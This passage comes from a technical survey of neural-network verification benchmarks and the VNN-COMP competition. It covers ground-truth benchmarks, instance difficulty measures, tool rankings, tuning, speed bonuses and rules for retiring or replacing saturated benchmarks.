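These totals partly measure which kinds of network a tool accepts. Marabou, for example, couldn't process any of the 57 attention and polynomial instances. On the remaining 168, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 142 and PyRAT 143. Although these totals are nearly equal, the tools have different strengths. PyRAT solved all the MEAP instances and NeuralSAT fewer than half, whereas NeuralSAT led on the exact-radius instances.

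The polynomial instances have weaker labels than the others. The developers placed each input close to a known point on the boundary between two classes, then searched numerically from 50 random starting points for another part of the boundary inside the input set. They kept the instance if the search found no intersection. Like an attack that finds no counterexample, such a search does not prove that none exists, so these 22 answers are very likely correct but not proved.

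Marabou gave five false "violated" answers, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. The developers attribute many of these to numerical tolerances, which matter most when ε is just below the exact radius. In the competition, a tool would also have had to supply a counterexample that passed the organisers' check.

The developers also tested verifiers on violated instances, with ε just above the exact radius, and found one bug that led to false "holds" answers. It was in an open-source verifier that they do not name. A classifier with five classes is not robust if any of the four wrong classes can match the correct class's score, so a verifier has to check four conditions. A preliminary step in this verifier appeared to return only the result of the last condition. If the second class could match the correct class's score but the fifth couldn't, the verifier could answer "holds". The verifier's developers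 have fixed the bug.

### Measuring what makes an instance hard

VeriStress-GT comes with a Difficulty Profile, a set of five numbers that anyone can estimate without running a verifier. The earlier example, *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* + 0.5) − ReLU(*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, illustrates them. If *f*(*x*) must stay above −0.1, the margin is *f*(*x*) + 0.1.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value for the example |
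|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | The smallest margin among sampled inputs | 0.1 |
| Relative interval gap | How far interval bounds fall below that margin, divided by the margin | (0.1 + 0.9)/0.1 = 10 |
| Unstable fraction | The share of unstable neurons | 1 |
| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of different slopes found by sampling | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Effective gradient dimension | How many inputs the margin depends on at a typical point | 0.25 |

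To find the effective dimension, one computes the gradient at each sample and divides the square of the sum of its entries' absolute values by the sum of their squares. A gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4. The example gives only 0.25 because *f* is flat over three quarters of its range.

Different hard instances stand out on different measures. The last 16 MNIST_FC instances have interval gaps of at least 200,000, far above the rest, which suggests that their bounds are loose. Seven OVAL21 instances that at most two verifiers solved have an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on MNIST_FC. In these seven instances, the margin depends on so many inputs that splitting a few of them helps little.

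A high unstable fraction had little effect on timeouts when the effective dimension was small. This fits the earlier results on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs.

The profile suggests reasons for a timeout but doesn't prove them. The developers tried many other measures and dropped most of them, usually because those measures correlated weakly with running times or timeouts. If they chose the final five using the same instances they later analysed, the profile may be less informative on new networks than it appears. A better test would change one quantity at a time, as the constructors allow, and predict which tool slows down.

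### Neural networks as C programs

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test tools that check the program a device runs, including its rounding, instead of the mathematical function it implements. The benchmark contains 912 C programs with known answers, 450 safe and 462 unsafe. They range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

The correct answer can change when a function becomes code. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, which computes *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, *x* = 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger *x* gives about 0.93749994, so the program violates this property.

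For functions of one number, Manino and colleagues could establish the answer by testing all roughly four billion 32-bit inputs. For larger programs, they used constructions such as SAT ReLU or relied on known counterexamples.

On average, eight general software verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%. The correct answers covered about 100 programs, half as many as the 201 that contain only a function or a single layer. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools can't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Under VNN-COMP's scoring rules, the average tool would have earned 1.1 points per program for its correct answers and lost 4.5 for its wrong ones.

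Software verifiers also have to account for rounding and memory, so they can fail on small networks that specialised verifiers solve in seconds. Because their problem is different and more detailed, this gap alone doesn't show that software verifiers are worse.

An unsolved benchmark can also encourage progress. Manino and colleagues report that most tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier, smaller version was released. The current version joined SV-COMP, the main software verification competition, in its 2026 edition.

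### Do synthetic networks predict performance on trained ones?

Nobody would deploy a network that encodes a random formula or memorises random labels. Most of these networks are also small. Those in SoundnessBench have at most 75 inputs, whereas the image networks in cifar100 have 3,072. A verifier could do well on these constructed networks and still struggle with networks trained for real tasks, or the reverse.

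It hardly matters for finding bugs that these networks are artificial. SoundnessBench compares its method to fuzzing, in which programmers feed artificial inputs to software to make it fail. A false proof on an artificial network still exposes a bug in the verifier, and the faulty pooling code in auto_LiRPA could have affected any network with the same kind of layer. Small networks even help, because more tools can process them and complete a proof.

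Claims about performance need more caution, because a tool that does better on MEAP can do worse on another benchmark. PyRAT solved all 14 MEAP instances and Marabou solved two, but on the trained networks of OVAL21, Marabou solved 20 of 30 instances and PyRAT solved eight.

The tools' rankings also differ between the two trained benchmarks. Of the five tools, PyRAT came first on MNIST_FC and fourth on OVAL21, while Marabou came third on MNIST_FC and first on OVAL21. Some of the difference in rankings between synthetic and trained networks may therefore be ordinary variation between any two benchmarks, but two trained benchmarks and five tools are too few to tell how much.

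Synthetic instances are most informative when they isolate one difficulty and a developer wants to know whether a new technique handles it. If a tool with better branching solves more MEAP instances but no more cifar100 instances, the technique works as designed, but something else limits the tool on cifar100.

The exact-radius method partly answers the objection, because it works on any ReLU network that the solver can handle, including trained ones. A proposer could train small networks on real data, calculate the exact radius for each input, and create one instance with a perturbation radius just below that value and one just above it. The main obstacle is network size. The exact-radius networks in the VeriStress-GT experiments had two hidden layers with at most 100 neurons each, which makes them far smaller than the image classifiers on which the leading verifiers still fail.

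## When to keep, retire or replace a benchmark

VNN-COMP has no rule for retiring a benchmark. Its suite changes when people propose new problems and the competing teams vote on which ones to score. In recent years this process has added many benchmarks and removed very few.

### How VNN-COMP renews its suite

Anyone can propose a benchmark, including companies that don't enter a tool. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set May 8 as the deadline for new benchmarks, May 29 for the vote and June 30 for the final version of each tool. Teams could therefore expect more than seven weeks to adapt their tools to the new problems.

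According to Brix and colleagues' review of the first three years of the competition, each team could propose one benchmark in 2021 and propose or endorse two in 2022. Since 2024, the teams have voted on benchmarks instead. A benchmark needs half the votes to enter the regular track and one vote to enter the extended track. The table shows how the suite has grown.

| Year | Main or regular track | Extended track | Unscored |
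|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | none | 4 |
| 2024 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 2025 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 2026 | 24 | 6 | 0 |

A benchmark stays in the competition if at least one team votes for it, and voting hasn't retired any benchmark in the three years. The regular track has also become easier to enter, since 60% of the benchmarks reached it in 2024 and 80% in 2026.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the ten benchmarks that counted towards the score that year. All ten were in the 2026 regular track in some version, although four of them (ml4acopf, traffic signs, vggnet16 and vit) were not in the regular track in 2024. Of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, 15 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, four have 2026 and five have no year. Three of the four 2026 benchmarks are new versions of cGAN, relusplitter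 and SoundnessBench, so only Challenging Certified Training was a new problem.

Ladner and colleagues report the outcome of the vote but not the teams' reasons. The scoring rules give teams a reason to keep easy benchmarks. Each of the nine tools that solved all of linearizenn got 100 points for it. A team whose tool is sure to get those points has little to gain from voting against the benchmark, even if the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the established verifiers.

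### What a new random seed can and cannot renew

Proposers can also renew a benchmark by drawing new instances. The organisers encouraged scripts for this in 2021 and made random instances mandatory in 2022. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams finalised their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public.

Drawing new instances doesn't stop teams from tuning to the networks, which usually stay the same. Brix and colleagues note that in 2022 teams could, in practice, choose settings for each network.

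Drawing new instances from the same source is unlikely to make a solved benchmark demanding again, because they are about as hard as the old ones. If a tool solves all *n* instances of a random draw, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on at most about 3/*n* of everything the proposer could have drawn. For safeNLP, with 1,080 instances, that limit would be 0.28%, so a second draw of the same size would contain at most about three unsolved instances on average.

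The calculation assumes that nobody tuned the tool to the first draw. If the tool fails on many more instances in the second draw than in the first, tuning is a likely explanation. Redrawing a solved benchmark is therefore a useful way to check for tuning, though it doesn't replace harder problems.

Redrawing isn't possible for ACAS Xu or tllverifybench, which have no random draw to repeat.

### Reasons to keep a saturated benchmark

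Most of the errors occur on easy benchmarks. In the 2026 regular track, the tools other than Agate received 180 penalties for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. Of these, 167 were on benchmarks that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved completely, so without those benchmarks the competition would have recorded only 13. There were fewer separate bugs than penalties, because NeuralSAT and nnenum received 140 of the 180 on a single benchmark, safeNLP.

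A solved benchmark can serve as a regression test, which checks that a change to a program hasn't broken something that used to work. A last-minute bug in Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. Agate received 955 penalties, including 46 on ACAS Xu, which has only 47 violated instances. A trial run on ACAS Xu would have revealed the bug within minutes. Shriver has since fixed it and extended his tests.

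Old benchmarks also give new teams somewhere to start. Brix and colleagues advise newcomers to test on past benchmarks and begin with ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. In 2022, 18 teams registered but only 11 submitted a tool, and the organisers suspected that having to support so many different benchmarks put some teams off. A suite of only the hardest problems would probably discourage more.

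A solved benchmark can still matter to the people who proposed it. Collins Aerospace contributed collins_rul_cnn as a realistic example from aviation, where certification authorities must approve machine-learning products. Although it no longer distinguishes the best tools from one another, it gives engineers useful evidence that networks of this kind can be verified.

Finally, a benchmark that never changes provides a fixed reference across years. ACAS Xu is a good reference for new tools, but the only further progress it can show among the leading tools is in speed.

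### Reasons to retire one

The time limits of all 30 benchmarks in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours per tool. At the 2022 price of about three dollars an hour, running a tool that used every limit in full would cost about $440, and running thirteen such tools about $5,800, not counting test runs. Ladner and colleagues mention the high cost of running all submissions on Amazon's machines. They have published the evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers, and the companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the 2026 computation.

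The five regular benchmarks that don't separate the three highest-placed tools (ACAS Xu, collins_rul_cnn, dist_shift, linearizenn and tllverifybench) account for 38.3 of the track's 132.2 hours, or 29%. Dropping them would save less time than that, because tools stop as soon as they have an answer. PyRAT takes about five minutes of solving time on ACAS Xu, while n2v could take up to 2.2 hours on the 68 instances it doesn't solve. Most of the running time on a saturated benchmark therefore comes from the weaker tools, for which it is still informative.

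Saturated benchmarks also compress the scores. Each of the top three tools got 500 points from these five benchmarks, which is 21% of α,β-CROWN's total. Dropping them would leave the gaps between those three unchanged, but it would change the ranking further down, as the table shows.

| Tool | Score on all 24 | Points from the five | Score on the other 19 | Place on 24 | Place on 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
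| NNV | 1,149.5 | 436.9 | 712.6 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 468.4 | 587.1 | 6 | 8 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 293.1 | 707.4 | 7 | 6 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 390.9 | 593.6 | 8 | 7 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 159.2 | 506.1 | 9 | 10 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 134.0 | 516.3 | 10 | 9 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 334.1 | 155.2 | 11 | 11 |

If the ranking left out five benchmarks and used the other 19, CORA would fall from sixth to eighth, and nnenum would lose two thirds of its points. That ranking would be better for someone who wants to know which tool copes best with hard problems, but someone choosing a tool for small controllers might care more about the five omitted benchmarks.

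The most serious objection to keeping old benchmarks is that developers tune their tools to them. In 2023, NNV's developers used the same approach for every benchmark, with "no fine-tuning for individual benchmarks". By 2024 they were adapting it to each one. Their reasons aren't on record, but adapting a tool to a familiar benchmark is worthwhile because the same work helps again every year. Brix and colleagues warn that heavy tuning also undermines comparisons across years. A tool optimised for one year's problems may do badly on another year's for reasons unrelated to progress in verification.

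### Points for speed, and for easy counterexamples

When several tools solve every instance, running time is the obvious way to rank them. The 2021 speed bonus gave two points to the fastest tool and one to the runner-up, but times counted as equal if they differed by less than 0.2 seconds or were all below one second.

The 2023 edition was the first without this bonus. Brix and colleagues announced the change in that year's report without giving a reason. The 2024 and 2025 reports also describe the lack of a bonus as a difference from "previous years", although the change dates from 2023.

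The review of the first three years already called the measurement of start-up time flawed and said that start-up can dominate the total time on easy instances. PyRAT, for example, takes about 7.5 seconds to start. A 3% error in measuring that time is more than 0.2 seconds, enough to turn a tie into a win under the 2021 rule.

Another problem is that the bonus can go to tools that don't solve the whole benchmark. On the first ACAS Xu instance in 2026, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and ACT 1.36, so they would have received the bonus. PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck took between 2.06 and 3.62 seconds and would have missed it, although they are the three that solve the whole benchmark and need a tie-breaker.

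The speed bonus could also have outweighed much larger differences in ability. A tool that was fastest on every instance would earn 12 points per instance, while one that was never among the first two would earn 10, giving it a benchmark score of 83.3 out of 100. On the 13 regular benchmarks where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck tied in 2026, speed alone could have produced a gap of up to 217 points, more than three times α,β-CROWN's actual lead.

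Brix and colleagues suggest giving each tool a batch of properties with one time limit for the whole benchmark. The tool would start only once, as it would in most practical uses, and it could reuse parts of one proof in the next. It would also gain from recognising early which instances it cannot solve, because it could use the time on others. Under the present rules, a tool loses nothing by continuing until each instance's time limit expires.

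In 2021, the competition's organisers also ran a simple attack on every instance. If it found a counterexample, the instance was worth one point instead of ten. The organisers dropped this distinction in 2022.

The counterexamples found by SuperSimple's attack give a rough estimate of the rule's effect today. If each of the 662 it found on safeNLP were worth one point, SuperSimple's score would fall from 76.2 to 46.9, because it would earn 2,272 points to α,β-CROWN's 4,842. On the CORA benchmark, its score would fall from 96.7 to 87.0, assuming that α,β-CROWN found the same 126 easy counterexamples plus one harder one. The rule separates tools better without removing any instances, so the easy counterexamples can still expose false proofs.

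### Who proposes the benchmarks

Many benchmark proposers also develop a competing tool. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the regular benchmarks in 2026: cifar100, LSNC-ReLU, nn4sys, SoundnessBench, tinyimagenet, vit and yolo. Researchers at Stony Brook University, where Wehbe and Bak developed Vibecheck, proposed cGAN, linearizenn and vggnet16.

Brix and colleagues invite developers of specialised tools to submit a benchmark that shows off the specialisation. James Ferlez submitted tllverifybench, whose networks have a structure that his verifier, FastBATLLNN, exploits. FastBATLLNN could not compete on any other benchmark and came last in 2023.

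A team might choose problems that suit its own tool. As a check for this, the next table shows each tool's total 2026 score on its own team's benchmarks.

| Proposers' tool | Benchmarks | Its score on them | Best rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 | 643.9 | 646.1 (Vibecheck) |
| Vibecheck | 3 | 288.9 | 300.0 (α,β-CROWN) |
| NeuralSAT | relusplitter | 90.0 | 100.0 (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck) |
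| CORA | CORA | 92.1 | 100.0 (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck) |
| SuperSimple | Challenging Certified Training | 28.9 | 100.0 (α,β-CROWN) |

In every row, a rival did at least slightly better than the proposers' own tool. The first row is so close that without ACT's unconfirmed answers on vit, α,β-CROWN would lead Vibecheck by 682.4 to 680.8. Either way, nearly all of α,β-CROWN's overall lead comes from benchmarks that other people proposed. Without the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks and Stony Brook's three, α,β-CROWN still leads Vibecheck by about 56 points on the remaining 14.

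This doesn't fully answer the concern. Wehbe and Bak wrote Vibecheck when most of these benchmarks had been public for years, so they could design it to handle them. Established rivals do much worse on the seven. PyRAT, for example, averages 54 points on them, compared with 84 on the other 17. Part of that difference arises because the seven include some of the hardest problems in the suite, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

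Teams may also leave out networks that their own tools can't process, so more proposals from people without a tool would help. The organisers could also publish each team's official rank alongside its rank when its own benchmarks are excluded.

### How other solver competitions deal with easy problems

Other fields that compare automatic solvers have faced this problem for much longer. Their solutions would affect the VNN-COMP suite in quite different ways.

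SMT-COMP compares solvers for logical formulas that include arithmetic and other theories. It has excluded problems that every solver answered within a second in an earlier edition. If VNN-COMP adopted this rule unchanged, it would remove very few instances, because almost every instance has at least one tool that fails to solve it. SuperSimple, for example, solved none of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, so all 45 would stay. To remove more, the organisers would have to apply the rule to only a few reference tools.

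The SAT Competition, for solvers of Boolean formulas, has required each team to submit new problems, including some that are not trivial for an older solver but are within reach of the team's own. This renews the suite every year and gives teams equal influence over it, since each contributes the same number. VNN-COMP invites benchmark proposals but doesn't require them, which is how one team came to supply seven. The SAT Competition also ranks solvers by average running time, counting each timeout as twice the time limit. This rewards speed without a separate bonus and still penalizes a failure more than a slow answer.

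TPTP, a library of problems for theorem provers, keeps easy problems but rates their difficulty. The rating is the share of state-of-the-art systems that fail on a problem, from 0 if all of them solve it to 1 if none does. A system doesn't count as state of the art if another one solves everything it solves and more. On ACAS Xu, this rule would leave only α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, and all 186 instances would have a rating of 0. Developers of new verifiers could still use these instances, and the ratings would show that they are too easy to test the leading verifiers.

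MIPLIB, a collection of optimisation problems, sorts its instances into easy, hard and open. A standard solver can solve an easy instance within about an hour, a hard one needs more time or special methods, and nobody has solved an open one. Instances move between classes as solvers improve.

Challenging Certified Training shows how verification instances could be classed as easy, hard or open. If "easy" means that some tool solved the instance within the competition's time limit, 39 of the 60 instances are easy. Six more are hard, because α,β-CROWN solved them only in the longer runs that Kaulen used for the selection. The remaining 15 are open. These counts depend on matching the published results to Kaulen's running-time bands, but they describe the benchmark better than a solved share of 63%. Next year's results would also show which instances had changed category.

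An easy task with a known answer is still a valid test of correctness, however many tools solve it. In SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers that NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined in 2026, each task has an expected answer, and tools must support both proofs and errors with a witness, which is evidence that another program can check. VNN-COMP has this kind of information for only a few benchmarks, such as SAT ReLU.

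### What the organisers plan

Ladner and colleagues repeat the call for scored tracking benchmarks. In 2023, Brix and colleagues had proposed more specifically that the organisers pick one challenging and representative benchmark each year and keep it as a scored extra in later editions. They thought keeping all the old benchmarks would be too much work for the teams.

A tracking benchmark has to stay fixed for results to be comparable, but the longer it stays fixed, the more teams can tune to it. One solution is to score tools on both a fixed set and a fresh draw from the same source. Challenging Certified Training would suit this, because Kaulen has already measured 60,000 properties. Each draw needs three timeouts per network, and even the network with the fewest has 132, enough for 44 draws without repetition. If a tool improved on the fixed set but not on the fresh draws, the improvement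 would probably be due to tuning.

Brix and colleagues suggest reducing tuning by restricting it on some or all benchmarks, and by generating random networks as well as random properties. Teams would then have to write tools that choose their own settings. Such tools would also help people who use verifiers on new problems, since choosing good settings by hand takes detailed knowledge of the tool.

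For benchmarks with known answers, Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using those answers to judge the tools. A tool that wrongly answered "holds" would then lose points even if no competitor found the counterexample.

In the longer term, the organisers want checkable proofs of "holds" answers. For a verifier that uses branch and bound, such a proof could list the final cases and the bound for each one. In the earlier example with *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* + 0.5) − ReLU(*x*), the proof would contain the split at *x* = 0 and one bound on each side. A checker would confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that both bounds are valid, without having to search for the split. Real proofs can be very large. On the CIFAR-10 network in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 branches per property on average, so a proof might have to record around 100,000 final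 cases. Brix and colleagues suggest starting with a separate category in which tools provide proofs.

They also propose a category for tools that only search for counterexamples. Benchmarks such as monotonic_acasxu and smart_turn_multimodal, where every property is violated, would fit better there than in a ranking of verifiers.

### A decision table

The organisers could keep scoring a benchmark, delete it, or turn it into an entry test that every tool runs before the competition for no points. The table combines the evidence from 2026 with the practices of the other competitions, and it applies only once someone has checked the results for crashes and doubtful answers.

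| What the results show | Example from 2026 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every established tool solves everything | linearizenn | Make it an entry test and stop scoring it |
| The leaders solve everything, but newer tools don't | ACAS Xu | Keep it for newcomers and as a fixed reference, and leave it out when comparing the leaders |
| One tool solves everything, and close rivals miss many instances | nn4sys | Keep scoring it, and prepare a harder version |
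| A simple baseline solves nearly everything | malbeware | Replace the instances with harder ones on the same networks |
| The leaders tie, with instances left unsolved | CORA | Keep the unsolved instances, remove most of the easy counterexamples and raise the time limit |
| Every property is violated | monotonic_acasxu | Add properties that hold, or move it to a category for counterexample search |
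| No tool has found a counterexample | vit | Add violated instances before relying on the scores |
| Everyone's answers can be checked against known ones | SAT ReLU | Keep it as a correctness test even after every tool solves it |
| The original question has an answer | tllverifybench, now that general verifiers solve all 32 instances | Retire it from scoring and keep the files public |
| Many instances are unsolved, and the leaders differ | Challenging Certified Training | Fix one set for tracking progress, and draw a fresh one each year |
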